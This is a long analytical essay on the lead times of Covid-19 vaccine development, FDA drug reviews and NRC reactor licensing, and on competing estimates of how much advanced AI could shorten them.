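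The design was quick because researchers had already solved the hardest problems. They had studied the spike protein since the outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012. The protein changes shape when it meets a cell, and antibodies against the new shape may not stop the virus. Researchers working on MERS had found that changing two of the protein's amino acids holds it in its original shape, and both companies used that change. Other scientists had spent decades learning how to get mRNA into cells without provoking a harmful immune reaction. In 2016 the US government awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop an mRNA vaccine against Zika, and the safety data from that work helped the company start human trials of its Covid-19 vaccine sooner.

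A vaccine against a virus from an unfamiliar family could have taken much longer. Scientists have had HIV's genetic sequence since the 1980s and still have no vaccine against it.

### Overlapping the steps

Vaccine makers normally run their trials one after another, so that they can stop spending if a candidate fails. According to CEPI, Phase 3 typically takes 26 to 48 months and regulatory review about 12. For the first Covid-19 vaccines, Phase 3 took about four months and review took less than a month.

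Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates and doses side by side. They then expanded their American Phase 1/2 trial into a Phase 2/3 trial with about 44,000 participants instead of setting up a new one. They reached Phase 3 less than 14 weeks after the first volunteer. Moderna ran separate Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials and took 19 weeks, but it had started earlier, so its Phase 3 trial began on the same day as theirs.

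Pfizer already had a partnership with ICON, a company that runs clinical trials, and enrolled 30,000 people in 54 days at about 150 sites. That is around 200 people per site, while Insilico plans to enrol six or seven per site over 26 months in its rentosertib trial. Vaccine trials can accept almost any healthy adult, and in 2020 many people wanted to take part.

CEPI estimates that companies cut the idle time between steps from about 12 months to less than three weeks, partly by letting teams make decisions without waiting for several layers of managers. Pfizer used AI to clean its trial data as they came in. It had a final database 22 hours after the last entries, compared with the usual three to six weeks. Regulators saved time with rolling reviews, in which they read each set of data when it was ready instead of waiting for a complete application.

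Manufacturing was the most expensive at-risk work. AstraZeneca, which developed another vaccine with the University of Oxford, began commercial production in early summer, while Phase 2 was still under way. Moderna planned to run its plant 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Early production had little effect on the date of authorisation, but it meant doses were ready when authorisation came. American hospitals gave their first Pfizer–BioNTech vaccinations outside trials three days after the FDA's decision.

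### Paying for vaccines that might fail

Governments took on much of the financial risk. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government gave Moderna about $955 million for development and ordered 100 million doses for another $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no US development money but had a $1.95 billion order that depended on authorisation, and Germany granted BioNTech up to €375 million.

Some of the money went to candidates that failed or arrived late. The US government promised Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine that produced too weak an immune response in older people, and a reworked version wasn't approved in Europe until November 2022. Australia ordered 51 million doses from a University of Queensland project, then cancelled the order when the vaccine caused false positive HIV tests in some volunteers. Germany invested €300 million in CureVac, whose first Covid-19 vaccine was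 only 48% effective.

Backing several candidates at once led to these losses, but it avoided waiting for one to fail before trying the next. If each candidate has a 40% chance of success, independently of the others, backing six instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one vaccine from 40% to 95%. The real advantage was smaller, because most candidates targeted the same protein and could have failed for the same reason.

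Vanity Fair (2023) argues that the vaccines would probably have taken years without the government's involvement. That is plausible for Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, but less so for Pfizer, which could afford its own trials.

### What stayed on the critical path

The table divides each programme into steps that had to follow one another. The companies didn't publish the third row in this form, so it is the time left over between the start of Phase 3 and the application.

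| Step | Pfizer–BioNTech, days | Moderna, days |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence to first volunteer | 103 | 65 |
| First volunteer to start of Phase 3 | 95 | 133 |
| Enrolling half the participants, and preparing the application | 35 | 38 |
| Interval between the two doses | 21 | 28 |
| Two months of follow-up after the second dose | 60 | 60 |
| FDA review | 21 | 18 |
| Total | 335 | 342 |

The third row covers only half the participants because the FDA asked for a median of two months' follow-up. People who joined late therefore did not delay the application.

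Immunity also takes time to develop, but this wait overlapped with the follow-up. Pfizer and BioNTech counted cases of Covid-19 from seven days after the second dose, or 28 days after the first. Moderna counted them from 14 days after the second dose, or 42 days after the first, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. Some protection develops sooner. The *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020) shows that the vaccine and placebo groups fell ill at the same rate for about 14 days after the first dose, after which cases almost stopped in the vaccine group.

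### Waiting for infections

To compare the groups, the companies had to wait for participants to catch the virus in everyday life. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) required an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. By the formula for trial events in the previous section, a trial of a vaccine that is truly 60% effective needs about 134 cases to have a 90% chance of putting that lower end above 30%, and Pfizer planned for 164.

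About 0.6% of the placebo group fell ill each month. At that rate, a placebo group of 18,000 people would have roughly 110 cases a month. If the vaccine were 60% effective, the placebo and vaccine groups together would have about 150 cases a month, so reaching 164 would take a little over a month once everyone was enrolled and vaccinated. If the virus had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have taken most of a year. AstraZeneca reduced the risk of such a delay by adding trial sites in Brazil and South Africa when cases were low in the northern hemisphere.

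The vaccines worked so well that far fewer cases would have been enough to show it. In Pfizer's final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and eight in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95%. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* gives Moderna's count as 185 and 11. Pfizer had planned to look at the results after 32 cases. With a 95% effective vaccine, only one or two of those would have been in the vaccine group. It dropped that analysis after talks with the FDA, and had 94 cases by the time it looked in November. By then, safety follow-up was holding up the application more than the number of infections. Pfizer waited another 11 days to apply, mainly because too few participants had reached two months of follow-up.

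### Why the FDA asked for two months

Krause and Gruber, then senior vaccine officials at the FDA, explain the choice of a two-month follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020). Harms that a vaccine might plausibly cause generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves doctors some time to notice and investigate them. The first wave of antibodies peaks two to four weeks after vaccination, so the second month may also show whether protection is fading quickly.

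Two months of follow-up was already a compromise, because the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up for full approval. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its emergency listing. Some of the FDA's outside advisers worried that two months was too short, according to slides from the FDA (2020).

The timing was also political. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked the stricter guidance before the FDA issued it on 6 October. Because Phase 3 trials started on 27 July, the guidance made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible.

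### The floor for the same kind of trial

Taking the faster company's time for each step in the table gives a total of 294 days. CEPI reached a similar answer, 250 to 300 days, by combining the best practices of all the developers it studied while keeping a full Phase 3 trial.

With much better preparation, the minimum time would be shorter. Suppose a company has its first batch after 35 days, which CEPI thinks is achievable for mRNA, and takes 28 days to check both doses in a small trial. Half the Phase 3 participants then join within a week, receive their doses 21 days apart and complete 60 days of follow-up, and the FDA decides a week later. The total is 158 days, which in 2020 would have meant authorisation in mid-June, almost six months sooner.

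To meet this minimum schedule, Pfizer would have needed tens of thousands of trial doses by mid-March, hundreds of sites ready to open, enough infections near those sites and the right dosage at the first attempt. The dose interval and the two months of follow-up took up 24% of its actual schedule but would take up 51% of this one. Cutting the follow-up to one month would shorten the minimum to 128 days.

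### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a deliberate-infection trial, also called a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them all to the virus. They don't have to wait for people to catch the virus by chance, and they need far fewer volunteers. If exposure infects half of unprotected volunteers and the vaccine is 90% effective, a trial with 50 people in each group would have about 25 infections in the placebo group and two or three in the vaccine group.

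British researchers later showed that such a trial was possible. From March 2021 they put the virus into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29. About half became infected and none became seriously ill. But this was only a first step, meant to find a suitable dose of virus, and it began more than four months after the government announced funding. A team that started in February 2020 and worked at that pace could have infected its first volunteers in June and perhaps had vaccine results by August, three months before Pfizer did.

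Dario Amodei suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the whole programme might have taken about two months. That would be close to the biological minimum. Moderna's first batch took 42 days, partial protection takes another 14, and an infection takes several more days to show up. Even with a single dose and a challenge virus ready to use, that comes to more than 60 days. A two-month schedule would also leave almost no time to choose a dose or look for side effects.

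### Rare harms, older patients and public trust

Critics of a faster route say that a trial with 100 people can't show that a vaccine is safe for billions. Supporters can answer that a company could run a separate safety trial at the same time, giving the vaccine to thousands of other volunteers. The FDA wanted a month of follow-up after the final dose for well over 3,000 recipients, and a safety trial could provide this without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

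These trials were all too small to detect the rarest harms. Among the roughly 21,700 people who received the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in its trial, a harm affecting fewer than one person in 7,000 could easily have produced no cases. Doctors recognised heart inflammation in young men after mRNA vaccines, and dangerous blood clots after AstraZeneca's, only when millions of people had received them. A few more months of follow-up would probably not have revealed either problem.

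A bigger difficulty with challenge trials was that researchers could ethically infect only young, healthy people, while older people were much more likely to die of Covid-19. The Sanofi–GSK vaccine showed that a good immune response in younger adults doesn't guarantee one in older people. Researchers could have compared antibody levels between age groups, but in mid-2020 nobody knew what level was enough to protect someone.

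Regulators also feared that a vaccine might make the illness worse, as a vaccine against another respiratory virus had done in infants in the 1960s. The FDA therefore generally wanted to see at least five severe cases in the placebo group. Pfizer's trial had nine in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group. A challenge trial can't settle this question because it is meant to avoid severe cases.

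Regulators could instead have authorised vaccines based on antibody levels. Russia did so on 11 August 2020, before Phase 3 had begun, and China authorised two vaccines that summer. CEPI says this caused no evident harm. But officials couldn't tell from antibody levels how well the vaccines would work, and a trial in Brazil later found that one of the Chinese vaccines, Sinovac's, was only about 50% effective. When the American scientist Steven Salzberg proposed skipping Phase 3 that August, other scientists objected strongly, and he soon admitted his mistake, according to Respectful Insolence's *Should we bypass phase 3 trials of a COVID-19 vaccine?* (2020).

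In *My vaccine crackpottery*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson weighs the delay against public trust. He counts 10,000 Covid-19 deaths for every day of waiting, but also cites polls in which 16% to 40% of Americans said they would refuse a vaccine. More might have refused one that came out after a month or two. Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the follow-up below two months could destroy the scientific credibility of the decision.

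The figure of 10,000 deaths a day overstates what an earlier decision could have prevented, because few doses were available. Pfizer expected to make only 50 million by the end of 2020, enough for 25 million people worldwide. Still, countries gave the first doses mainly to health workers and the very old, so even a few million doses in September could have saved many lives.

Early authorisation also has a scientific drawback. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that once a vaccine is available, trial participants on placebo will get it too, which ends the long-term comparison between the groups.

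The case for starting challenge trials in early 2020 looks strong on balance, provided they ran alongside a large safety trial. They might have saved two or three months. The case for authorising vaccines on antibody levels alone was much weaker, because nobody yet knew how well those levels predicted protection.

### A vaccine in 100 days

CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, and the G7 group of large economies endorsed this goal in 2021. For Covid-19, it would have meant a vaccine in April 2020, after about 2 million recorded cases instead of almost 70 million, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*

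| Step | Days | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a vaccine and make the first batches | 30 | A prototype for a related virus already exists |
| Test it in a growing number of people | 60 | One dose is enough, or early immune signs predict the effect of two |
| Authorise it for people at highest risk | 10 | Regulators have reviewed the data as they arrived |

This is well below the 158-day floor because the plan requires different evidence. Regulators would authorise the vaccine once it had produced the right immune response, before anyone had measured how many infections it prevented. Larger trials would continue during the rollout. The immune response would serve as a surrogate endpoint, with the usual risk of being misleading. CEPI would accept that risk only in a severe outbreak, and at first only for the people most likely to benefit. It expects other cases to take up to 300 days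 or more.

Regulators already do something similar for new versions of familiar vaccines. On 30 June 2022 the FDA asked manufacturers to update their Covid-19 boosters for the latest Omicron variants, and authorised the new boosters 62 days later. It relied on animal tests and on human data from closely related versions. By then, hundreds of millions of people had received the original vaccines, so regulators knew much more about them than they would about a vaccine for a new virus.

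Most of the work in CEPI's plan has to happen before an outbreak. Fewer than 30 families of viruses are known to cause disease in humans, and CEPI wants prototype vaccines for the most dangerous ones. It also wants trial sites that stay active between outbreaks, and factories that can switch to a new vaccine within days or weeks. AI could help design the prototypes and may find signs of immunity that appear before the usual response at 14 to 21 days. CEPI says gaps in biological knowledge limit this work more than computing does.

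Two outbreaks of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, show how much time preparation can save. When the first began in Uganda in September 2022, the first trial doses took 79 days to arrive, and by then there were no new cases. When the next began in January 2025, doses were already in the country and a trial started after four days. But only 14 people fell ill, too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

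Money has been harder to secure. CEPI sought $3.5 billion for its five-year plan, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at a summit in March 2022. The G7's plan also covers tests and treatments. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) is the latest yearly review. Collin-Lefebvre's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* reports that the previous one, from January 2025, found "encouraging progress" but warned that "significant work remains".

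Later in 2025 the US government withdrew much of its support for mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest to adapt. In May it cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million, mostly for a bird flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. In December CEPI offered up to $54 million so that Moderna could take the bird flu vaccine into its final trial.

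## Waiting for a regulator: drug approvals and reactor licences

The FDA took about three weeks to authorise each of the first Covid-19 vaccines for emergency use. It normally spends eight months to a year reviewing a new drug. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recently took nearly two years to let a company start building one reactor. Reviewers spend much of their time reading, checking and writing, which AI does quickly. But an application also waits for busy staff, for the company's answers and for steps that the law requires.

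### A year at the FDA

A drug application contains trial results, data on individual patients, a description of the manufacturing and a proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a new molecule, the agency then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug could be a significant improvement for a serious condition, which makes 12 or eight months in total. It can also decide sooner. The FDA negotiates these deadlines with drug companies, whose fees pay for much of the work.

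Doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists each review part of the application. They rerun the company's analyses and send it questions, while inspectors may visit the factory. If the company replies with a large amount of new data, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months.

In difficult cases, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it doesn't have to follow. The agency must announce the committee's meeting at least 15 days ahead and set aside an hour for the public to speak. The public has no other formal chance to comment on a drug application, because most of it is confidential.

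A rejection delays a drug by longer than the review itself takes. In a *JAMA* paper, Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA studied 302 applications for new molecules from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved half of them the first time and another 71 after at least one resubmission. The median delay for those 71 was 435 days. The FDA aims to finish a second review in two or six months, depending on how much has changed, so companies probably spent most of the delay fixing the problem. AI that caught a weak analysis or a manufacturing fault before submission could therefore save over a year.

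### Vouchers for a decision in two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promised a decision in one to two months for drugs that served a national priority, such as an unmet medical need, lower prices or manufacturing in the United States. By November 2026 it had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). It had rejected one, bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

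The table covers the first seven approvals. The review times are estimates from Prime Therapeutics' *What payers need to know about accelerated drug approvals*, and the last column comes from a letter to the FDA from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group (CSPI, 2026).

| Drug | What the FDA approved | Review, days | Voucher announcement to approval, days |
|---|---|---|---|
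| Bizengri | New use, in bile duct cancer | 2 | 3 |
| Hernexeos | New use, in lung cancer | 44 | 112 |
| Foundayo | New obesity pill | 50 | 146 |
| Wegovy HD | Higher dose of an obesity drug | 54 | 133 |
| Tecvayli | New combination for a blood cancer | 55 | 80 |
| Augmentin XR | Antibiotic made in the United States | About 60 | 54 |
| Otarmeni | New gene therapy for deafness | 61 | 189 |

The reviews took 47 days on average, but 102 days passed between voucher and approval, partly because the review clock starts only when the application is complete. Companies submit their manufacturing data at least 60 days before the final part, according to FDA's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. The whole process takes about three and a half to four and a half months, including those 60 days, a filing check of two to three weeks and a review of one to two months.

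That is still much faster than a year, though a year isn't quite the right comparison. Only two of the seven drugs were new molecules, and the FDA's usual deadline for a new use of an existing drug is ten months at most. The agency must also have reviewed most of the Bizengri application before it awarded the voucher.

In January 2026 the FDA postponed four decisions, according to a Reuters report summarised in BioSpace's *FDA delays decision for Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron, other priority voucher awardees*. Foundayo's target date moved by 13 days, though its approval on 1 April still came seven weeks before its original deadline. Bitopertin's moved by two weeks because of questions about how well it worked and whether people might abuse it. Reviewers added more than a month for Tzield, a diabetes drug, after finding reports of two seizures, a blood clot and a death. The delays are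 mildly reassuring, because they suggest that reviewers could still take more time when they found a problem.

### Criticism of the vouchers

CSPI objected most strongly to how the FDA chose the drugs. Ten of the 22 belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and CSPI could find no stated reason for 13 of the awards. The FDA published its selection criteria in January 2026, after it had picked 18 drugs. Senior officials, some of them political appointees, also discussed each application with the reviewers. In response to such concerns, the FDA said its scientific centres made the final decisions and applied the usual standards.

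Other critics worried about the pace. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. CSPI cites a news report that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time. A voucher makes other companies' applications wait longer, just as a priority lot in a chip factory delays the other lots. The FDA has few spare reviewers to make up for the delay, and it had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

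That month, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, which had awarded no vouchers since its founder, Commissioner Marty Makary, left in May. The health department says the programme is still running. Fast reviews don't seem to depend on it, though. In August the FDA approved daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug, a month after the company completed its submission (Wu, 2026, *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA*). The drug had a voucher, but McGovern reports that it didn't go through the voucher council and that its timeline was typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under older procedures.

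### TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming

TerraPower is building a 345 MW reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming. Liquid sodium cools the reactor instead of water, so the NRC had to review a type of power reactor that it hadn't approved for more than 40 years. Most of the dates below come from Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) and Power Magazine's *A Historic First*.

| Date | Step |
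|---|---|
| March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit |
| May 2024 | NRC accepts the application and aims to decide by August 2026 |
| June 2024 | TerraPower starts building the non-nuclear part |
| July 2025 | NRC brings its target forward to the end of 2025 |
| October 2025 | NRC finishes its environmental review |
| December 2025 | NRC finishes its safety review |
| 4 March 2026 | NRC's commissioners approve the permit |
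| February 2031 | Construction ends (planned) |
| Late 2031 | Full power (planned) |

TerraPower waited 23 months from application to permit, five months less than the original schedule and about two months more than the revised one. The NRC often says that it finished the review in 18 months, which counts only the staff's work after the agency had accepted the application. TerraPower had met with the agency for years before submitting the 14,000-page application.

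In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. TerraPower's permit took almost four months longer than that, even counting from the date the NRC accepted the application.

The permit allows TerraPower to build the reactor, but the company needs an operating licence to run it, and the NRC will have to check the safety of the plant as built. If TerraPower applied only when construction ended in February 2031 and the NRC took 18 months, the plant could not open until August 2032. To reach full power in late 2031, the date expected in a notice from Wyoming's environment department (WDEQ), the company will have to apply by about early 2030 and update the application as it builds.

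The first review delayed the project less than its length suggests. TerraPower argued that about two thirds of the plant, including the turbines and heat storage, fell under Wyoming's rules instead of the NRC's, and started construction 21 months before it had the NRC's permit. The project is also years behind its original 2027 target for other reasons. In 2022 TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years because Russia had been the only commercial supplier of the fuel it needed.

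### Hearings and public comments

American law requires a hearing before the NRC can issue a construction permit, even if nobody objects. At the hearing, the commissioners examine whether the staff's review was good enough. For TerraPower, the staff submitted its main testimony on 18 December 2025 and the commissioners decided 76 days later.

People who live near a proposed reactor, among others, can also ask for a contested hearing on a specific objection, and have usually had 60 days to do so. A panel of legal and technical judges hears evidence from both sides. Such hearings often took years, partly because they waited for the staff to finish its technical review. Under a rule the NRC completed in October 2026, they will begin as soon as the judges accept an objection, and the agency aims to finish most within about a year and the simplest in six months (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes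 Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). The rule applies only to new cases, so nobody knows yet whether the judges will meet those targets.

The public can also comment on the environmental review. The NRC's rules have allowed at least 45 days for comments on a draft, and another 30 days have to pass between the final version and a decision. Neither period seems to have delayed TerraPower, because the safety review took two months longer than the environmental one. Removing them would not have sped up the decision, and local people would have had less time to read a long technical document. AI could help residents more than the agency, by finding the pages that matter to them.

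### How much of the time is reading?

Neither agency publishes a breakdown of its review time, so the estimates below are rough. Judging by the voucher reviews, drug reviewers who put other work aside can finish in about four months, including the time the company takes to answer questions. New molecules probably need a little longer. TerraPower's acceptance check took two months and its mandatory hearing took two and a half. The NRC cut nine months from its original staff schedule by using a core team and holding audits, in which reviewers go through documents with the company's engineers instead of exchanging formal letters. Much of the original schedule was therefore probably time spent waiting.

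| Use of time, months | New drug, standard review (12 months) | TerraPower's permit (23 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and analysis | 3 to 5 | 10 to 13 |
| Waiting for the applicant | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Queueing for busy staff | 5 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
| Steps fixed by law | Less than 1 | 2 to 3 |

If AI did all the reading and analysis instantly, and nothing else changed, the drug would still take seven to nine months and the reactor ten to 13. But the queue would shrink too, because AI would also speed up the other applications that take up most of the reviewers' time. In the simple queueing model from the start, an application takes ten months on average when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and each application needs a month of work. If AI did a third of that work, the reviewer would be busy 60% of the time, and an application would take less than two months on average.

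Turbine buyers can't get this benefit from faster thinking, because furnaces and forges limit output. Regulators could lose it if a government cut staff until the remaining reviewers were as busy as before, or if companies with AI sent in many more applications.

### AI in the application and the review

Drug companies already use AI to draft the reports that go into an application. McKinsey, which helped the American drug maker Merck develop such a tool, says the tool cut the time for a first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, says Anthropic's model Claude has reduced drafting from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. People still have to check the draft, so the real saving is smaller, and it comes before the FDA's review begins. In nuclear power, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced in 2025 that they were developing AI to assemble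 safety reports for permits and licences.

The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Before the launch, one official said it had cut review tasks from three days to minutes. A few weeks later, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies, so someone has to check its answers against the documents. The agency doesn't appear to have published how much sooner it reaches decisions with Elsa. Power Magazine attributes the faster TerraPower review to the core team and the audits, and doesn't mention AI.

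### Do faster reviews let through more harm?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2008 study in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, in which Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. The interval is wide because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis didn't support the conclusion. Carpenter's team corrected the data but stood by its main finding. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

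A 2017 study in *JAMA* by Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety problems, such as withdrawals and serious new warnings, but those reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest. Haste explains this pattern less well than the possibility that reviewers approve clearly good drugs early and argue about doubtful ones until the deadline. A quick review doesn't seem dangerous in itself, but a deadline may be if it forces a decision before reviewers have settled their doubts.

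CSPI cites a study in *The BMJ* that found that drugs approved through the FDA's expedited programmes between 1997 and 2014 had a 38% higher rate of safety changes to their labels. Many of those programmes also let companies apply with less trial data, so the difference could come from shorter testing instead of shorter review. The voucher drugs are too new to provide much evidence, and there is even less for reactors because the NRC has licensed few new ones in recent decades and serious accidents are rare.

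### What a delay costs

A slow review can also lead to deaths, though nobody can identify which patients died because of it. Patients with advanced pancreatic cancer often live less than a year, so many of those alive when a company applies for approval will die before a 12-month review ends.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to compare the two kinds of harm in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2008 by studying the 1992 law that introduced company fees and deadlines at the FDA. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure is deliberately high because it attributes all the harm from those drugs to the law, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the study is stronger evidence for shortening the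 wait than for reviewing drugs less carefully.

The harm from delaying a reactor depends on what it would replace. The NRC saved five months against its original schedule for TerraPower's plant. Running 90% of the time, the plant would generate about 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours in five months. In a 2007 review in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from electricity generation in Europe caused about 25 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours for coal and three for gas. At those rates, opening five months sooner would prevent about 28 deaths if the plant replaced coal and three if it replaced gas. Modern American power stations are probably cleaner, which would lower both numbers.

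There is a strong case for speeding up drug reviews by reducing the time applications spend in a queue, but a weak one for shortening the final discussions about a doubtful drug. The voucher programme cut some time from both.

### Submitting in parts

Rolling submission, which helped the Covid-19 vaccine makers, lets reviewers read the manufacturing data while the last patients finish the trial. This can remove months of review from the critical path, but only if reviewers are free to start. Both the agency and the company risk wasted work if the trial fails.

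Reactor developers also seek to start work before full approval. In September 2026 Blue Energy submitted the first part of its application for a plant in Texas and asked to begin the deep foundations and shaft early (World Nuclear News' *Blue Energy submits first construction application to NRC* (2026)). If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed but later refused the full permit, the company would have paid for foundations and a shaft it couldn't use.

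### Approving a design once

The NRC can certify a standard reactor design so that companies wanting to build it don't have to defend the design again. NuScale applied for certification of its small reactor at the end of 2016 and received it in early 2023. Certification saves time on later plants, provided that their owners don't change the design.

A second review can be much quicker even if the design isn't certified. When Kairos Power applied to build Hermes 2, a pair of test reactors similar to its first, the NRC needed 60% fewer staff resources than for the original. TerraPower's permit doesn't approve the Natrium design, so the company's next plant will need another review, but the NRC staff will already know the answers to most of their questions.

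Two recent rules apply the same idea. One lets companies reuse safety findings from demonstration reactors that the US Department of Energy or Department of War has authorised. The other limits the NRC's outside safety committee to new or especially important questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). Neither would have helped TerraPower much, because its reactor was the first of its kind.

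### Using another country's review

Since 2024 the UK's medicines regulator has offered a decision within 60 days for many drugs that the FDA or another trusted agency has already approved, and within 110 days for more complicated ones. This doesn't shorten the wait for patients in the country that approved the drug first, and other regulators can repeat the first one's mistakes. Regulators can also review a drug at the same time. In Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, several countries do this for cancer drugs, so patients outside the United States don't have to wait for the FDA to finish.

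Reactor regulators are less advanced than drug regulators in using each other's reviews. TerraPower's design entered the UK's assessment process in June 2026, three months after the American permit (World Nuclear News' *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026)). The two governments had agreed in September 2025 that their regulators would use each other's work, aiming to review a design in about two years. British officials would still have to study each site, because an American review of a site in Wyoming doesn't cover flooding or evacuation routes on the English coast.

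## How far advanced AI could shorten these waits: the competing estimates

Forecasts of how very advanced AI could affect lead times range from gradual change over several decades to an economy that doubles in size every year. They differ partly because they measure different things. Some forecasters estimate how long a single project would take, while others estimate how many discoveries scientists could make in a decade or how quickly factories could multiply.

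### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in October 2024 that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He counts those five to ten years from the arrival of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This AI would have no body, but it could direct people and control laboratory robots.

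Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. More talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This example benefits from hindsight, though, because a researcher in the 1980s would have seen CRISPR as one oddity among many and would have needed experiments to find out which were useful.

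Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the average rate is the same. The difference follows from Amodei's view that experiments have a fixed delay and need some number of iterations. If each new treatment takes three successive one-year tries, none arrives in the first two years, however many projects run side by side, but 1,000 projects could all finish at the end of the third.

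Amodei allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well. The Covid-19 vaccines took slightly less, but the median innovative drug takes 8.3 years from its first human trial to approval, so ten years leaves time for only one try. Ten years would allow three tries at the pace of elexacaftor, the cystic fibrosis drug. The forecast therefore depends on AI finding drugs with very large effects for most diseases. Amodei accepts this and blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work.

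Even an excellent drug can require long observation. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within the same five to ten years, but says in a footnote that people may not know by then whether it has.

### What the measured speed-ups cover

Hebenstreit and colleagues based their estimates on 20 speed-up factors they found in 16 publications. Most fell into two clusters, a lower one below three and an upper one above ten for laboratory work and above 50 for mental work. They used a factor of two for current AI and took 25 and 100 from the upper cluster for the most advanced AI. The table shows some of the results they collected.

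| Task | Usual time | Time with AI or robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an encyclopaedia-style article | 10 to 40 hours | 8 minutes | 75 to 300 |
| Planning and running a study on a computer | 7 to 14 weeks | About 8 hours | 150 to 300 |
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| Engineering a better protein | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 1 to 2 |

The protein project took six months, including shipping delays. Its researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. A commercial laboratory claimed to produce publishable data in a day instead of the usual three months, but said the time to publication only halved, from about two years to one.

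Hebenstreit and colleagues call their factors conservative because some publications reported higher ones. But developers have little reason to publish results for a system that saved no time, so these publications probably overstate the typical gain.

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight biomedical researchers, who had each led or coordinated a study in a leading journal, whether these speed-up factors were plausible for that study. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought a factor of 100 was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about forming hypotheses, and seven thought a factor of 25 was too high for running experiments. Half found a factor of 100 plausible for preparing a manuscript.

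Eight people are too few to settle much. Even if they had been a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. The sample was not random, as Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge. Also, people who know how experiments go wrong aren't necessarily good at predicting what future AI will be able to do.

The researchers' doubts also matter less than they seem to. Their own studies had taken 72 months on average, about 52 of them spent on mental work. The table applies the formula for total time to such a study, assuming that either a quarter or half of the 20 months of laboratory work is fixed.

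| Speed-up of thinking | Speed-up of laboratory work | Total if 5 months are fixed | Total if 10 months are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 6.1 months | 10.9 months |
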